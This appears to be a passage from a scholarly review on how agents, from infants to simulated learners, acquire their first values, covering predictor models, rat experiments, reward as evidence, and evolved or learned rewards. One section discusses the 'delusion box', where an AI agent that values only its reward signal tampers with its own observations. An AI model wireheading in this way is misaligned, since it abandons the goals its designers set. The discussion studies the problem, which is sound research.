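2. She eats one. Inborn circuits detect the salt on her tongue and make her salivate. If her body is short of salt, they also issue a reward.
3. Predictors compare these events with what they had predicted. One predicts reward in general, and many others each predict a particular bodily reaction, such as salivation or nausea. Each one that was wrong adjusts its connections from whatever the child was thinking about, in this case the cracker.
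4. The next time she thinks of a cracker, the predictors respond before she tastes anything.
5. The steering part combines their predictions with the current state of her body, which makes the thought of eating a cracker more or less appealing. She acts on the most appealing plan she has thought of.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a simpler version, in which an agent starts with no desires and a little "demon" edits them to match its rewards. If the agent's desire for something is 10 but the reward is −5, a demon with a learning rate of 0.2 would lower the desire to 7 after the first disappointment and 4.6 after the second. The demon changes whatever is on the agent's mind at the time, without understanding what the desires are about.

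The model avoids Turner's obstacle because the concept of a cracker can form anywhere in the learning part. Genes have to determine only where the predictor for salivation sends its output, which they can do before the predictor has learned anything. This is close to the reply about bodily signals but adds a mechanism.

The predictors can also connect a reward to the wrong thing. Someone who wins a prize might credit her hard work or her lucky underwear, depending on what she is thinking about. Once one concept predicts a reward accurately, a second concept that predicts the same reward becomes only weakly attached to it, much as in blocking. Byrnes uses this to explain why a person who loves candy doesn't automatically start to want the brain signals that candy causes when she learns about them.

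The same reasoning applies to health. By the time a child understands what it means to be healthy, food, warmth and the absence of pain already predict most of her bodily rewards, so the new concept should gain value mainly when it predicts rewards that they don't. After a long fever, for example, everything may feel better than she expected. If she is thinking "I'm well again", that thought gets some of the credit. Under this model, then, the thought of being well can acquire a weight, but the weight would usually come late and depend on what the child has been through.

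Values learned this way may also be inconsistent. A man might dislike the thought of getting up early for a run but like the thought of getting fit, although he would be doing the same thing. Strictly speaking, he doesn't yet have a utility function, because a utility function assigns one number to each outcome, however he describes it.

### Salt, sugar water and watermelon

The salt experiment is a good test of the model, because the rats rushed to a lever that had brought them only disgusting salt water. According to Byrnes, the rats had learned to expect salt when the lever appeared, and the drugs changed how the steering part responded to this prediction, not the prediction itself. Suppose the salt predictor's output is 0.9 for the salt lever and 0 for the lever that nothing followed. If the steering part multiplies this output by −4 in a normal rat and by 3 in a salt-deficient one, the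 value of the salt lever goes from −3.6 to 2.7. The value of the other lever stays at 0, so the model explains why the rats still ignored it.

In a similar test, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Like Balleine's full rats, they seem to have needed to experience the reward in their new bodily state.

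Byrnes suggests that distance from the reward matters because predictions of particular bodily reactions fade within a few seconds or a few steps, while the general prediction of reward extends much further. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water came the instant it withdrew, but the sugar water was several steps away from its lever. Rats that had never drunk the sugar water while thirsty had only a general sense, learned while hungry, that pressing the lever was a good idea.

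Dickinson noticed something similar in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged.

Several results would count against the model:

- **Distance makes no difference.** If salt-deficient rats ran through a long maze for salt that they had only ever found disgusting, the prediction of salt could hardly be fading as fast as Byrnes thinks.
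- **The effect extends to an artificial need.** Suppose experimenters made rats depend on a chemical that their ancestors never needed. No inborn circuit would respond to a shortage of it, so the rats should have to learn its value by experience.
- **The effect survives without the predictors.** Byrnes places the predictors of bodily reactions in and around the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. If rats without these predictors still rushed to the salt lever, something else must have told the steering part to expect salt.

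The results with Balleine's rats support the claim about distance, but Byrnes knew of them when he developed this explanation. He has also disowned an earlier explanation, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as full of mistakes. He doesn't specify exactly how fast the predictions fade, which makes it easier to fit the model to results after the fact. An experiment that varied only the delay between the lever and the salt would be a better test.

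### Specifying a goal before the agent knows the world

A designer could avoid relying on rewards by describing the goal in advance and leaving the agent to find what fits the description. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed this to keep artificial agents from deceiving themselves. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change what it observes. An agent that values only a reward signal will use the box if it is sure enough that the box exists, like a rat that drinks saccharin while it starves. If the box would give a reward of 1 and acting without it gives 0.7 on average, their argument implies that the agent will choose the box once it is more than about 77% sure that the box exists.

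Hibbard's agent first learns a model of the world, then calculates utility from the model instead of from its observations. He compares this to caring about his dogs. When they are out of sight he can't observe their happiness, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he values their being happy there. The agent's utility for its history *h* of actions and observations is

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* given *h*) × u(*h*, *z*),

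where each *z* is a way the hidden parts of the world might have been. If the agent is 90% sure that the dogs are happy, and assigns 1 to their being happy and 0 to their being unhappy, the result is 0.9. A film of happy dogs would raise this number only if the agent took it as evidence about the real ones.

But the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the designer can build in both the model and the utility function. If nobody knows anything about the environment, a utility function of this kind is impossible. The physical world falls in between. The designer knows that it contains people, for example, and can describe them with text, pictures and recordings. The agent then tries to match these descriptions to something in its model.

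The agent also needs a reason to act while it is still learning. Hibbard gives it a temporary utility function that rewards learning about the world, and has it switch to the permanent one when its predictions are accurate enough. So even this agent's first utilities come from its designer, who gives it something like curiosity.

Hibbard says that if nothing in the model matches the description, the agent either fails or keeps searching. A false match could be worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong thing without any sign of error, as a chick does when it follows a person. Hibbard demonstrates his approach with two simple examples but offers no general proof that it prevents self-deception.

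His approach lets an agent value its actual condition rather than the signals of it. An agent with a good description of health could refuse a drug that made it feel well while it was dying. But a newborn's genes would have to supply that description, and Turner's argument suggests that genes can supply only simple cues. Byrnes's model needs no description of health, but any weight it produces depends on what the child happens to be thinking about when she feels better.

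### Reward as evidence about values

In the accounts described so far, rewards create learned values. John Wentworth and David Lorell propose instead that rewards are evidence about values a person already has. They start from ordinary remarks such as "I thought I wanted it, but then I tried it and it was pretty meh." Someone who says this seems to be correcting a belief about her own values, not just reporting that her desires changed. Pollock's traveler, who discovers that she doesn't enjoy foreign travel, fits this description well. But Pollock treats how much a person likes her situation as the final test of what she values, while Wentworth and Lorell hold that a feeling can mislead, like any other evidence.

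Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. A woman tries it without knowing what it is and enjoys it, so she concludes that she values it. When someone tells her about the larvae, she feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values the dish. Then she hears that escamoles are very healthy. This brings no new pleasure, but she already values health, so she raises her estimate again. Finally, she reflects that her aversion to putting insects in her mouth is automatic, which makes her disgust weaker evidence about her values. She partly reverses the earlier reduction, though she may still feel disgusted.

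Suppose the taste and the health benefits make her 80% confident that eating escamoles fits her values. She thinks she has a 30% chance of feeling disgusted if it does fit and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Once she feels disgusted, Bayes's rule lowers her confidence to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18), or about 57%. But if an automatic aversion would disgust her in nearly any case, the chances might be 90% and 95%. Her confidence then falls only to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.19), or about 79%, because the disgust is almost no evidence of whether eating escamoles fits her values.

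A learner that only stores the value of past rewards might start with a value of 0.8 for escamoles. If the disgust counts as a reward of −1, a learning rate of 0.3 lowers that value to 0.26. Understanding where the disgust came from brings no new reward, so the value stays at 0.26. Simple reward learning therefore doesn't explain how that understanding could change the value, as Wentworth and Lorell's proposal does.

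But Byrnes's model can also explain this case. The thought "this is healthy, and my disgust is only a reflex" differs from "I'm eating larvae", and it may be more appealing because the woman has learned to value health and good sense. She could then eat the escamoles while still feeling disgusted. We couldn't tell from her behavior whether she had discovered a value or found a more attractive way to think about the meal. Byrnes objects that "learning about" one's values implies a fact that one's desires gradually approach, and he doubts that such a fact exists.

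A reader asked where the values themselves come from, as opposed to people's beliefs about them. Wentworth agreed that this was the right next question but only partly answered it. He said that human values aren't a single thing, and that some of a person's beliefs about them may correspond to something real while others don't. This leaves the bootstrapping problem unsolved, because reward can't be evidence of a newborn's values unless she already has some. Treating reward as evidence of values seems more plausible for deliberate preference formation, when an adult has many desires and asks which to trust.

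It is also unclear why the woman should discount her disgust but not her enjoyment. Her aversion to insects may not be inborn, since people in Mexico City eat escamoles as a delicacy. Her liking for the taste may well be partly inborn, and she could discount it for the same reason. If she discounted both reactions, only the value of health would be left to guide her, and the example takes that value for granted.

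## A first utility function built step by step

No single work seems to make all four claims, but several combine some of them. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023), a survey, describes an agent that starts with inherent values and acquires others, which experience then modifies. The forum post *everything you want is learned and that changes everything* divides the work between two kinds of learning. Classical conditioning creates desires, and operant conditioning creates the motivation to act on them. The post sums this up in a formula:

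motivation = desire × instrumental clarity.

Instrumental clarity is learned knowledge of which actions bring about what an agent wants. A newborn has none, so by this formula she has no motivation to act, however hungry she is. Something else has to make her act the first time, and it might be salience.

Wang (2025), in *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more detailed account, in which an agent has two utility functions. The primary one is inborn and values raw sensations, such as sweet tastes positively and sour ones negatively. The secondary one contains what the agent has learned. When an inborn reaction occurs, every concept that is active, or was active just before, gains some of its value. Each concept has a trace that rises while the concept is active and then fades:

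new trace = α × old trace + (1 − α) × (1 if the concept is active, 0 if not).

The concept gains value equal to its trace times the strength of the reaction, times an inborn weight for that pairing. Suppose α is 0.5 and a bell rings one step before food arrives. The bell's trace is 0.5 when it rings and 0.25 when the food comes, so if the reaction strength and the weight are both 1, the bell gains 0.25. If we ignore the spread of value between concepts, the bell gains the same amount at every well-separated pairing until its value reaches a fixed limit. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the gains instead shrink as the bell comes to predict the food.

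Wang says little about how the agent then chooses. The model below adds salience to account for the choice and uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule for learning. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

### An infant, a bottle and a bell

1. A hungry infant is born with a weight of 1.0 on food, 0.3 on being held and 0 on the sound of a bell. The first two give physical well-being a positive weight, through the signals that usually go with it.

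2. She can stay in her mother's arms, which is worth a certain 0.3, or squirm toward a bottle, which gets her food one time in five. By the true frequencies, squirming is worth 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2, so she should stay where she is. But the bottle holds her attention. With the discount factor of 1/3 used earlier, salience raises the weight on food from 0.2 to 0.43. Squirming is now worth 0.43, and she goes for the bottle.

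3. Her parents ring a bell before each meal. After five meals, at the learning rate used earlier, the bell is worth 0.83 to her.

4. She has just eaten, so food is worth 0. Her weight on the bell hasn't changed. If she can now have either the bell or a cuddle, she takes the bell.

| The infant's weights | Food | Being held | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| At birth, hungry | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| After five meals with the bell, hungry | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
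| After five meals with the bell, full | 0 | 0.3 | 0.83 |

She now values the sound of the bell as an end in itself, although evolution gave her no innate liking for bells, her parents were only announcing dinner, and she never chose to like the sound.

The figure of 0.43 in step 2 came from a choice between possible food and nothing, but here the alternative is being held. In Bordalo and colleagues' formula, the salience of getting the food is now 0.7 ÷ (1.3 + θ), and the salience of missing it is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + θ). Food stands out more only if θ is above 0.45. If θ is 0.1, missing out is more salient, the weight on food falls to 0.08, and the infant stays in her mother's arms. However, the formula includes only payoffs, and an infant can see a bottle but not the absence of one. The model therefore needs the added assumption that food stands out because it is in view.

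Operant learning begins when the infant does something to get the bell. Suppose she is full and by accident kicks a cord that rings it. The first ring is worth 0.83, which raises the value of kicking from 0 to 0.25. No food follows, so the bell's value drops to 0.58. After the second ring, kicking is worth 0.35, more than being held. It peaks at 0.37 after the third ring and falls to just under 0.3 after the fifth. The bell is already down to 0.29 after the third ring, so for a short time she habitually kicks for something she wants less than a cuddle. The bell will fade as an end unless meals keep following it when she is hungry.

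Wang would dispute the last row of the table. In Wang's theory, each learned value keeps a link to the inborn reaction that produced it, and satisfying the need switches off the learned value without erasing it. Without that link, Wang argues, hunger might trigger desires that an animal had learned when it was short of air. On this account, the infant would ignore the bell when full and value it at 0.83 again as soon as she was hungry.

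The evidence is divided. After devaluation, Parkinson's rats still worked for their cue, which suggests that the cue had a value independent of the reward. Rescorla's animals stopped responding to the light, which suggests that its value depended on a link to the reward. A more direct test would be to train hungry rats on a cue and then let some of them work for the cue alone when they were full. If Wang is right, the full rats shouldn't work for it.

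### What the result depends on

The same experiences can give an infant different preferences if they come in a different order. Suppose she hears the bell ten times while hungry, five times with food and five times without. If the meals come first, the bell's value rises to 0.83 and then falls to 0.14. If they come last, its value stays at 0 for the first five rings, since there is nothing to unlearn, and then rises to 0.83. She ends up preferring a cuddle to the bell in the first case, but not in the second.

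A slower learner depends less on the order. With a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the two infants end at 0.18 and 0.23, and both prefer the cuddle.

What she comes to want also depends on what she notices. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the bell rings. An infant who notices only the lamp will come to want the lamp. If she notices both equally, with a learning rate of 0.15 for each, they each end up at about 0.42. If the lamp appears only after the bell has reached 0.83, and she learns about both at the same rate, blocking keeps the lamp from gaining more than about 0.08. The order in which they happen to appear could therefore decide which she wants later.

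Her choices also affect what she can learn. Suppose squirming gets her the bottle 40% of the time, which makes it better than being held. She starts by valuing it at 0.43, and each failure lowers that value by 30%. Two failures in a row, which happen to 36% of such infants, bring it down to 0.21. She then stays in her mother's arms and, because she no longer squirms, never learns that the failures were bad luck.

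*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated agents that gave extra weight to an urgent need. An agent committed to relieving one need experienced a narrower range of bodily states, and its beliefs about the others stayed close to its initial assumptions.

Depending on early experience can sometimes be useful. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) describes simulated agents that come to prefer the kinds of observations they have already made. In some environments, agents whose preferences were based on their first observations tended to perform well. An agent that starts in a state it can survive in has some reason to prefer similar states. Presumably an agent that started somewhere dangerous would learn to prefer danger, unless innate affects counted against it.

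The order of events also matters in Wang's small simulation, which has only four concepts (food, home, an intruder and pain). The agent eats at home, is attacked there, then eats there again. Eating raises the value of home in the first phase but not in the last, because anger left over from the attack blocks the increase. The simulation only demonstrates how Wang's equations behave, but it is plausible that a meal does less to make a place attractive after something terrible has happened there.

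### Weights that go round in a circle

The infant's weights change when she eats, and this can make her choices inconsistent. Suppose she is old enough to trade and has been promised a cuddle for the evening. In the morning, when she is hungry, she values the cuddle at 0.3, a turn with the bell at 0.83 and food at 1.0, so she swaps the cuddle for the bell and then the bell for food. After lunch she is full, so the promised food is worth 0 to her, and she swaps it for a cuddle. If each swap took effort worth 0.1, she has lost 0.3 in effort and ended up with the cuddle she started with, although every swap was an improvement by her weights at the time.

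An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have circular preferences. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood lists transitivity among the conditions such an agent must meet, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C.

We can fix this by including her bodily state in the outcomes, so that food is worth 1.0 when she is hungry and 0 when she is full. The value of the promise then depends on how hungry she will be in the evening, and the cycle disappears. *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cognitive Modeling* (2024) formalizes a similar idea. It calculates the value of an action from the situation, the action and the current weights on the agent's needs, so one function covers the agent whether it is hungry or full.

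But the repair works only if the agent knows what it will need later and what the food will be worth to it then. Balleine's rats apparently had to eat the food on a full stomach before they knew what it was worth to them in that state. A young agent may therefore weigh outcomes differently as its body and surroundings change, rather than follow one utility function.

Turner and Quintin Pope describe adult values in much the same way. In their theory, which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes, values are influences on decisions, and each becomes active in particular contexts. If a friend's smile is rewarding, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought of telling a joke, and this creates an influence that favors friendship. The process doesn't guarantee that this influence will agree with the person's other ones.

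### Whether anything was bootstrapped

In *A computational model of affects* (2008), evolution presets the agent's utility function, and every goal derives from the agent's needs. A critic could argue that the infant was also born with a utility function, with 1.0 on food and 0.3 on being held, so the account assumes what it was supposed to explain.

The critic is right that the innate weights already form a small utility function. That function ends the regress because the infant inherited it instead of choosing it.

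However, the innate weights don't already contain the later ones. Two infants with the same innate weights can end up with 0.83 and 0.14 on the bell. And if the bell mattered only because of the infant's need for food, a full infant wouldn't want it. (If Wang is right that fullness switches the bell off, this second reply fails, but the first one still works.)

A utility function describes how strongly an agent wants things, so hers includes her desire for the bell even when her stomach is full. The critic might answer that the innate weights remain her real utilities and that this desire is a mistake. It may well be a mistake for her survival, but that doesn't change how strongly she wants the bell.

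### Whether there is one scale of value

In the model, milk, arms and bells all have values on a single scale. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that brains compute values on such a scale, but Shenhav thinks that they do and that the scale is affect.

In *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, Hadi (2026) describes a talk in which Shenhav argues that the brain uses one common code for value. People may value wine in one way and food in another, but if the brain pursued, say, utility and information as separate quantities, something would have to decide between them whenever they conflicted. That would be a homunculus, a little person in the head whose own choices need explaining. Shenhav proposes that the common code is affect, a sense of better or worse that the brain forms from raw signals from the body. It is present all day, not only during strong emotions.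 He compares it to the middle stage of vision, where the brain has assembled edges into surfaces but hasn't yet recognized objects. People then do whatever they expect will make them feel better or keep them from feeling worse.

The argument about the referee isn't conclusive, because a fixed rule can settle conflicts without one. An infant could be built to choose milk over arms, arms over the bell, and the bell over milk. The rule needs only a winner for each pair, not numbers. These choices form a cycle, which happens in two of the eight possible ways of choosing winners among three things. A single scale rules out cycles as long as the weights stay the same. That is a reason for evolution to favor a single scale, but it doesn't show that it has.

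Shenhav's view also predicts that a single representation of an outcome drives both reflexive and planned behavior. Balleine's full rats are hard to reconcile with this prediction, because they seemed to value the food differently from far away than from close up. These rats had learned what the lever delivered but seem to have misjudged how much they would enjoy it, whereas Shenhav argues that people more often misjudge what will happen than how it will feel.

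The hypothesis could also become true by definition. Wedgwood gives the example of someone who decides that "preferring" one thing to another just means expecting more money from it. Preferences are then transitive only because of how the person has defined them. If "affect" similarly meant whatever moves people to act, no behavior could count against Shenhav's hypothesis. He needs a separate way to measure affect, and one of his students has tried this. She asked people to list their goals for the next day and to rate how good or bad the results of pursuing or not pursuing each one would be. Their ratings of how bad it would be not to pursue a goal predicted their actions better than their ratings of how good it would be to pursue it. The study could have found no connection, so it tests whether anticipated feelings matter, though not whether everything shares one scale.

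Without such a scale, the infant could still prefer either milk or the bell to being held. But comparing 0.43 with 0.3 would be meaningless, and we couldn't use the model to explain how she weighs a chance of milk against the certainty of being held.

### Whether the numbers are only a description

Even if one set of numbers fits everything the infant does, the numbers may not correspond to anything in her head. Wedgwood distinguishes two views of utility. On the formalist view, the only psychological facts are about how an agent ranks things, and the utility function redescribes that ranking. On the realist view, the strength of a preference is also a psychological fact.

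The formalist view is hard to apply to infants because it requires an agent's preferences to meet all the conditions of a representation theorem. These include a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects, which no infant has. On the realist view, an infant can want milk much more than she wants to be held without having ranked everything else.

The model gives the realist something to test, because its numbers don't all come from choices. Experimenters could estimate the infant's learning rate from other tasks, then use it and the five meals to calculate the 0.83 before she has ever chosen the bell. The model also predicts that she will switch to being held after three rings without food. Experimenters couldn't predict when she would switch from a number fitted only to her past choices of the bell.

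If animals did switch on schedule, that would be good evidence that something in them tracks the value. Spurrett defends the realist position that evolved preferences are psychologically real states that roughly represent expected utilities. Stable choices alone don't support this view, since Srivastava and Schrater proved that an agent can make them without storing any utilities.

### When the agent begins to reflect

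The agent starts to form preferences deliberately when it can ask which of its wants to keep. By then it can react to thoughts as well as to tastes and sounds. Fehige describes the pleasure a parent takes in the thought of her children doing well. That pleasure gives weight to a proposition, and people reason about propositions.

When an agent first reflects on its desires, it still has to use weights it already has. Suppose the infant has become a girl who would rather ring the bell than sit with her mother, and she wonders whether to stop wanting the bell. If she uses all her weights, an hour with the bell is worth 0.83 and an hour with her mother is worth 0.3, so she should keep wanting the bell. If she leaves out the weight she is examining, as Callard's person with three values did, an hour with the bell is worth 0, so she should stop wanting it.

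Leaving it out seems fairer, but few of her weights would pass that test. Being held is also worth nothing if judged only by food and the bell. Food is an exception, because if she starved she would lose both the bell and her mother. So physical well-being will usually keep a positive weight when people reflect, whatever else they want.

She might also ask what it means that she likes the bell. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes says that someone can like communism, in the sense that thoughts involving it tend to appeal to them, without having made a meaningful judgment about anything in particular. Byrnes regards such likings as learned rules of thumb that help people reach real judgments. The girl learned hers when the bell meant dinner, and she can check whether it still does.

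*Value systematization* describes reflection as a search for simpler concepts that cover many existing values. A utilitarian, for instance, starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about welfare. According to the essay, people balance simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values they already have. The girl could combine food and being held into a single value, comfort, but the bell wouldn't fit. Dropping the bell would make her values simpler, but she would lose something she already values. How much she cares about simplicity and conservatism also depends on the weights she already has when she starts to reflect.

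Deciding to drop a desire doesn't get rid of it. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wishes he wanted to work. The wish doesn't motivate him, so he undergoes conditioning until he is motivated. The girl could do the reverse and weaken her desire to ring the bell by ringing it again and again without eating. She could choose this change by reflecting, but she would need the same kind of learning that first gave the bell its value to bring it about.

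She could come to reject every weight she started with by replacing them one at a time. She couldn't have a reason to reject them all at once, because if all her weights were zero, keeping them and dropping them would score the same. She might come to value honesty because her parents praise it, and later stop caring about praise because wanting it tempts her to lie. After enough such steps, she might no longer endorse any of her original weights, although each step relied on something she valued at the time.

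It may be harder to remove an innate weight than to disown it. In Wang's model, learned values can disappear, but inborn ones can only be exhausted for a while, as when a large meal uses up the liking for food. A hunger striker still minds being hungry but refuses food because something else matters more to him. Pain asymbolia shows that people can lose an innate weight altogether, but through brain damage rather than reflection.

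The girl could judge all her inherited wants by a standard independent of them only if reason can create a weight by itself. Hadi ends by quoting Schopenhauer's remark that a man can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills. On Shenhav's view, even someone who renounces comfort does so because of how she expects to feel if she doesn't. On this view, the girl can reject any one of her affects, but only because of another. She could reject all of them if the rationalist is right about the young man who saves for an old age he feels nothing about.

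## Simulated agents with built-in, evolved or missing rewards

In a simulation, a researcher can set an agent's starting weights, let them evolve over many generations, or leave them out to see what the agent does without them. No experimenter could take away all of a child's likes and dislikes. Simulated agents are too simple to show how infants actually get their values, but they can show whether a proposed way of getting values would work and what else has to be in place first.

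*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) points out that in most simulations the designer chooses both the reward and the terms in which the agent describes its situation. Such agents don't help with the bootstrapping problem, because their designer has already solved it.

### Goals that evolve

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world in which the agents' goals came from evolution. Each agent inherited two small neural networks, which are formulas with adjustable connection strengths that turn what the agent senses into an output. The evaluation network rated how good the current situation was and stayed fixed throughout the agent's life. The action network determined where the agent moved, and its inherited strengths could change during that life.

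After each move, the agent compared its new rating with the previous one. If the rating had gone up, the agent became more likely to make that move again in similar circumstances, and if it had gone down, less likely. Suppose an agent has inherited this rating, with each quantity between 0 and 1:

rating = 0.6 × energy + 0.4 × health − 0.5 × nearness of a predator.

The agent is healthy, its energy is 0.4 and it sees no predator, so the rating is 0.64. When it steps onto a plant and its energy rises to 1, the rating also rises to 1, and the agent becomes more inclined to approach plants. If a predator then appears right beside it, the rating drops to 0.5. An agent that had inherited a weight of −0.6 on energy would learn to avoid plants and would probably starve before it had offspring.

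The rating works as a utility function, and the change in the rating works as a reward, much as reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model is a reduction in drive.

Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world and tested it more thoroughly in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agents live on a 100-by-100 grid with plants, walls, predators, and trees to hide in. Each move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, so an agent starves after about 333 moves without food. Eating a plant restores its energy completely. An agent loses a tenth of its health when it hits a wall or meets a predator.

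They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps.

| Agents with neural networks | Average survival of the population (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Random networks that never change | 905 | 3% |
| Inheritance only | 837 | 2% |

Agents that simply moved at random lasted 864 steps on average.

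Inheritance and learning together worked best, but only by about 61 steps over learning alone. Agents in the learning-only populations presumably had random evaluation networks, so some would have been learning behavior that lost them energy. These populations still outlasted those that couldn't learn. Since a population survives as long as one agent is left, a few agents whose random ratings happened to favor food may have kept it going.

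The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of inherited goals, because the agents that inherited an evaluation network inherited their starting actions too. A population that inherited only the evaluation network would provide a better test. Switching from neural networks to short lists of if-then rules made more difference than inheritance did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo made that switch, populations lasted 1,277 steps with inheritance and 1,149 without it.

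A trial of 2,000 steps leaves little time for evolution, which may be why inheritance without learning did so badly. Ackley and Littman ran their world for more than three million steps and found that good inherited actions could shield bad inherited goals from selection. If an agent automatically walks toward plants, it eats whether or not it rates eating as good, so selection no longer removes agents with a faulty evaluation network. Similarly, if a newborn's reflexes got her all the milk she needed, selection would favor liking milk less strongly. We should expect innate affects to be most accurate where an animal's behavior depends on them.

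Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, thought that Ackley and Littman had made the problem too easy. The evaluation network received the agent's health and energy directly, and these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced, so evolution only had to put a positive weight on each. A real animal has to find the signals that correlate with reproductive success among many that don't.

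In one simulated world, a situation is a row of four digits, each 0 or 1, and each of the agent's four actions flips one digit. Rows with two 1s increase the agent's reproductive success, rows with three or four reduce it, and the rest have no effect. An agent at 0010 should flip one of the 0s, while an agent at 0110 should flip one of the 1s, because a third 1 would harm it. The agent has no prior information about which digits matter or whether any of them represent its own body.

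In some of these worlds, the agents evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve their reproductive success, while in others learning helped less. The evolved evaluations were also systematically distorted, often in ways that made the agents more likely to act well. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that the best weight on a step such as eating differs from its full value for reproduction.

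Batali and Grundy also noticed that the regress applies to learning and concluded that an animal can't have learned every evaluation that guides what it learns.

Later simulations let agents' goals change with their surroundings. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) combines learning agents with a simplified evolutionary process, because a fixed reward function limits how well agents can adapt. Ackley and Littman's agents could adapt their actions within a lifetime, but their goals were fixed at birth. Their simulation is therefore good evidence that inherited affects can get learning started, but not that learning creates new goals.

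### Starting with no preferences

An agent that values nothing at the start would test more directly whether agents need inherited weights. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) simulated one in *Active inference*. In the theory of active inference, agents act to learn about the world and to bring about the observations they expect. The theory treats an agent's preferences as expectations, and the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigns to it in those expectations.

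The agent moves around a frozen lake of nine squares. It starts in a corner, and two other squares hold a Frisbee and a hole, one in each. It can make up to 15 moves, but once it reaches the Frisbee or the hole, it stays there.

Sajid and colleagues first gave the agent a utility of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, so it expected the Frisbee about 3,000 times as strongly as the hole. It reached the Frisbee 99.9% of the time. When they removed these preferences and gave it no way to learn new ones, it still moved around to find out where things were, but it ended up at the Frisbee only half the time. Finding the hole was just as informative, since it showed that the Frisbee must be on the other square. Once such an agent knows where everything on the lake is, it has no reason to go anywhere.

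An ordinary reinforcement learner did worse when every reward was zero. It had no curiosity either, and it went round in circles until its 15 moves ran out.

In the next experiment, the agent could learn preferences from the results it encountered. It kept a count for each of three results: the positive score that came with the Frisbee, the negative score that came with the hole, and a neutral score. All the counts began at 1, and the labels "positive" and "negative" did not affect the agent's preferences. Each time the agent encountered a result, its count went up, and the agent came to prefer results with higher counts.

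Suppose each visit adds 1 to the count, and the strength of a preference is the result's share of the total.

| Visits to the hole | Preference for the hole | Preference for the Frisbee | Utility of the hole minus utility of the Frisbee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.79 |

After one visit, the hole has 2 of the 4 counts and the Frisbee has 1, so the utilities differ by log 2, or 0.69. The agent now has a reason to go back to the hole, and going back strengthens the preference. (The simulated agent kept separate counts for each point in an episode, so it could prefer safe ice at first and the hole later.)

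Sajid and colleagues ran the simulation ten times for each of two kinds of outcome. In one set of runs, the agent kept falling into the hole and learned to seek holes, which became attractive because it had met them first. In the other, it kept finding the Frisbee and learned to seek Frisbees. When the agent also had to learn about the lake, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

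This agent starts with a utility function that assigns every outcome the same number, the case in which the representation theorems failed. It then acquires real preferences without ever using expected utility to choose them, so an agent doesn't need inborn likes and dislikes to get a utility function.

The agent still needed curiosity, which made it move in the first place, and the counting rule, which turned familiarity into value. If the rule had lowered the agent's preference for a result each time it occurred, the same agent would have learned to avoid whatever it already knew. Its designers chose the rule and the three results it would count, so the agent had no more choice than a newborn has in liking sugar. The rule resembles the innate weight on familiarity that Spence proposed to explain why newborns work to hear a story their mothers read aloud before birth.

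Sajid and colleagues don't regard the hole-seeking agent as a failure, because it has settled into a stable pattern of behaviour. But holes in this simulation can't hurt it. Under the same rule, an infant who began by grabbing hot pans would learn to keep grabbing them, a problem that Srivastava and Schrater's account shares. Infants with different early experiences would also develop opposite tastes, whereas newborns differ little from one another in how they react to sugar and quinine. The counting rule seems a plausible source of harmless preferences, such as one for a particular voice, but a poor source of preferences about food and pain.

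### Building learned values on inborn ones

Wang's theory, with its inborn and learned utility functions, covers the step that Ackley and Littman left out. However, much of it consists of assumptions, which Wang describes as unproven but biologically plausible.

Wang assumes that the agent forms concepts without a reward or teacher, that only a few of its cells are active at a time, and that simple features such as edges come before complex ones such as objects. Cells that don't yet stand for a concept might start with a small positive value. The agent would then seek out anything that activated them, which would look like curiosity.

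The theory also assumes that evolution has adjusted how strongly each inborn reaction attaches to different concepts. This seems to conflict with Turner's argument that genes can't encode where a concept will form. Wang suggests that genes need to encode only roughly which layer of the network will contain a type of concept. They could make a pleasant smell attach to whole objects rather than to edges, without specifying any particular object. That would explain why a child comes to like her mother rather than the outline of her mother's sleeve. It wouldn't let genes target a concept like cheating, the kind of case that worried Turner.

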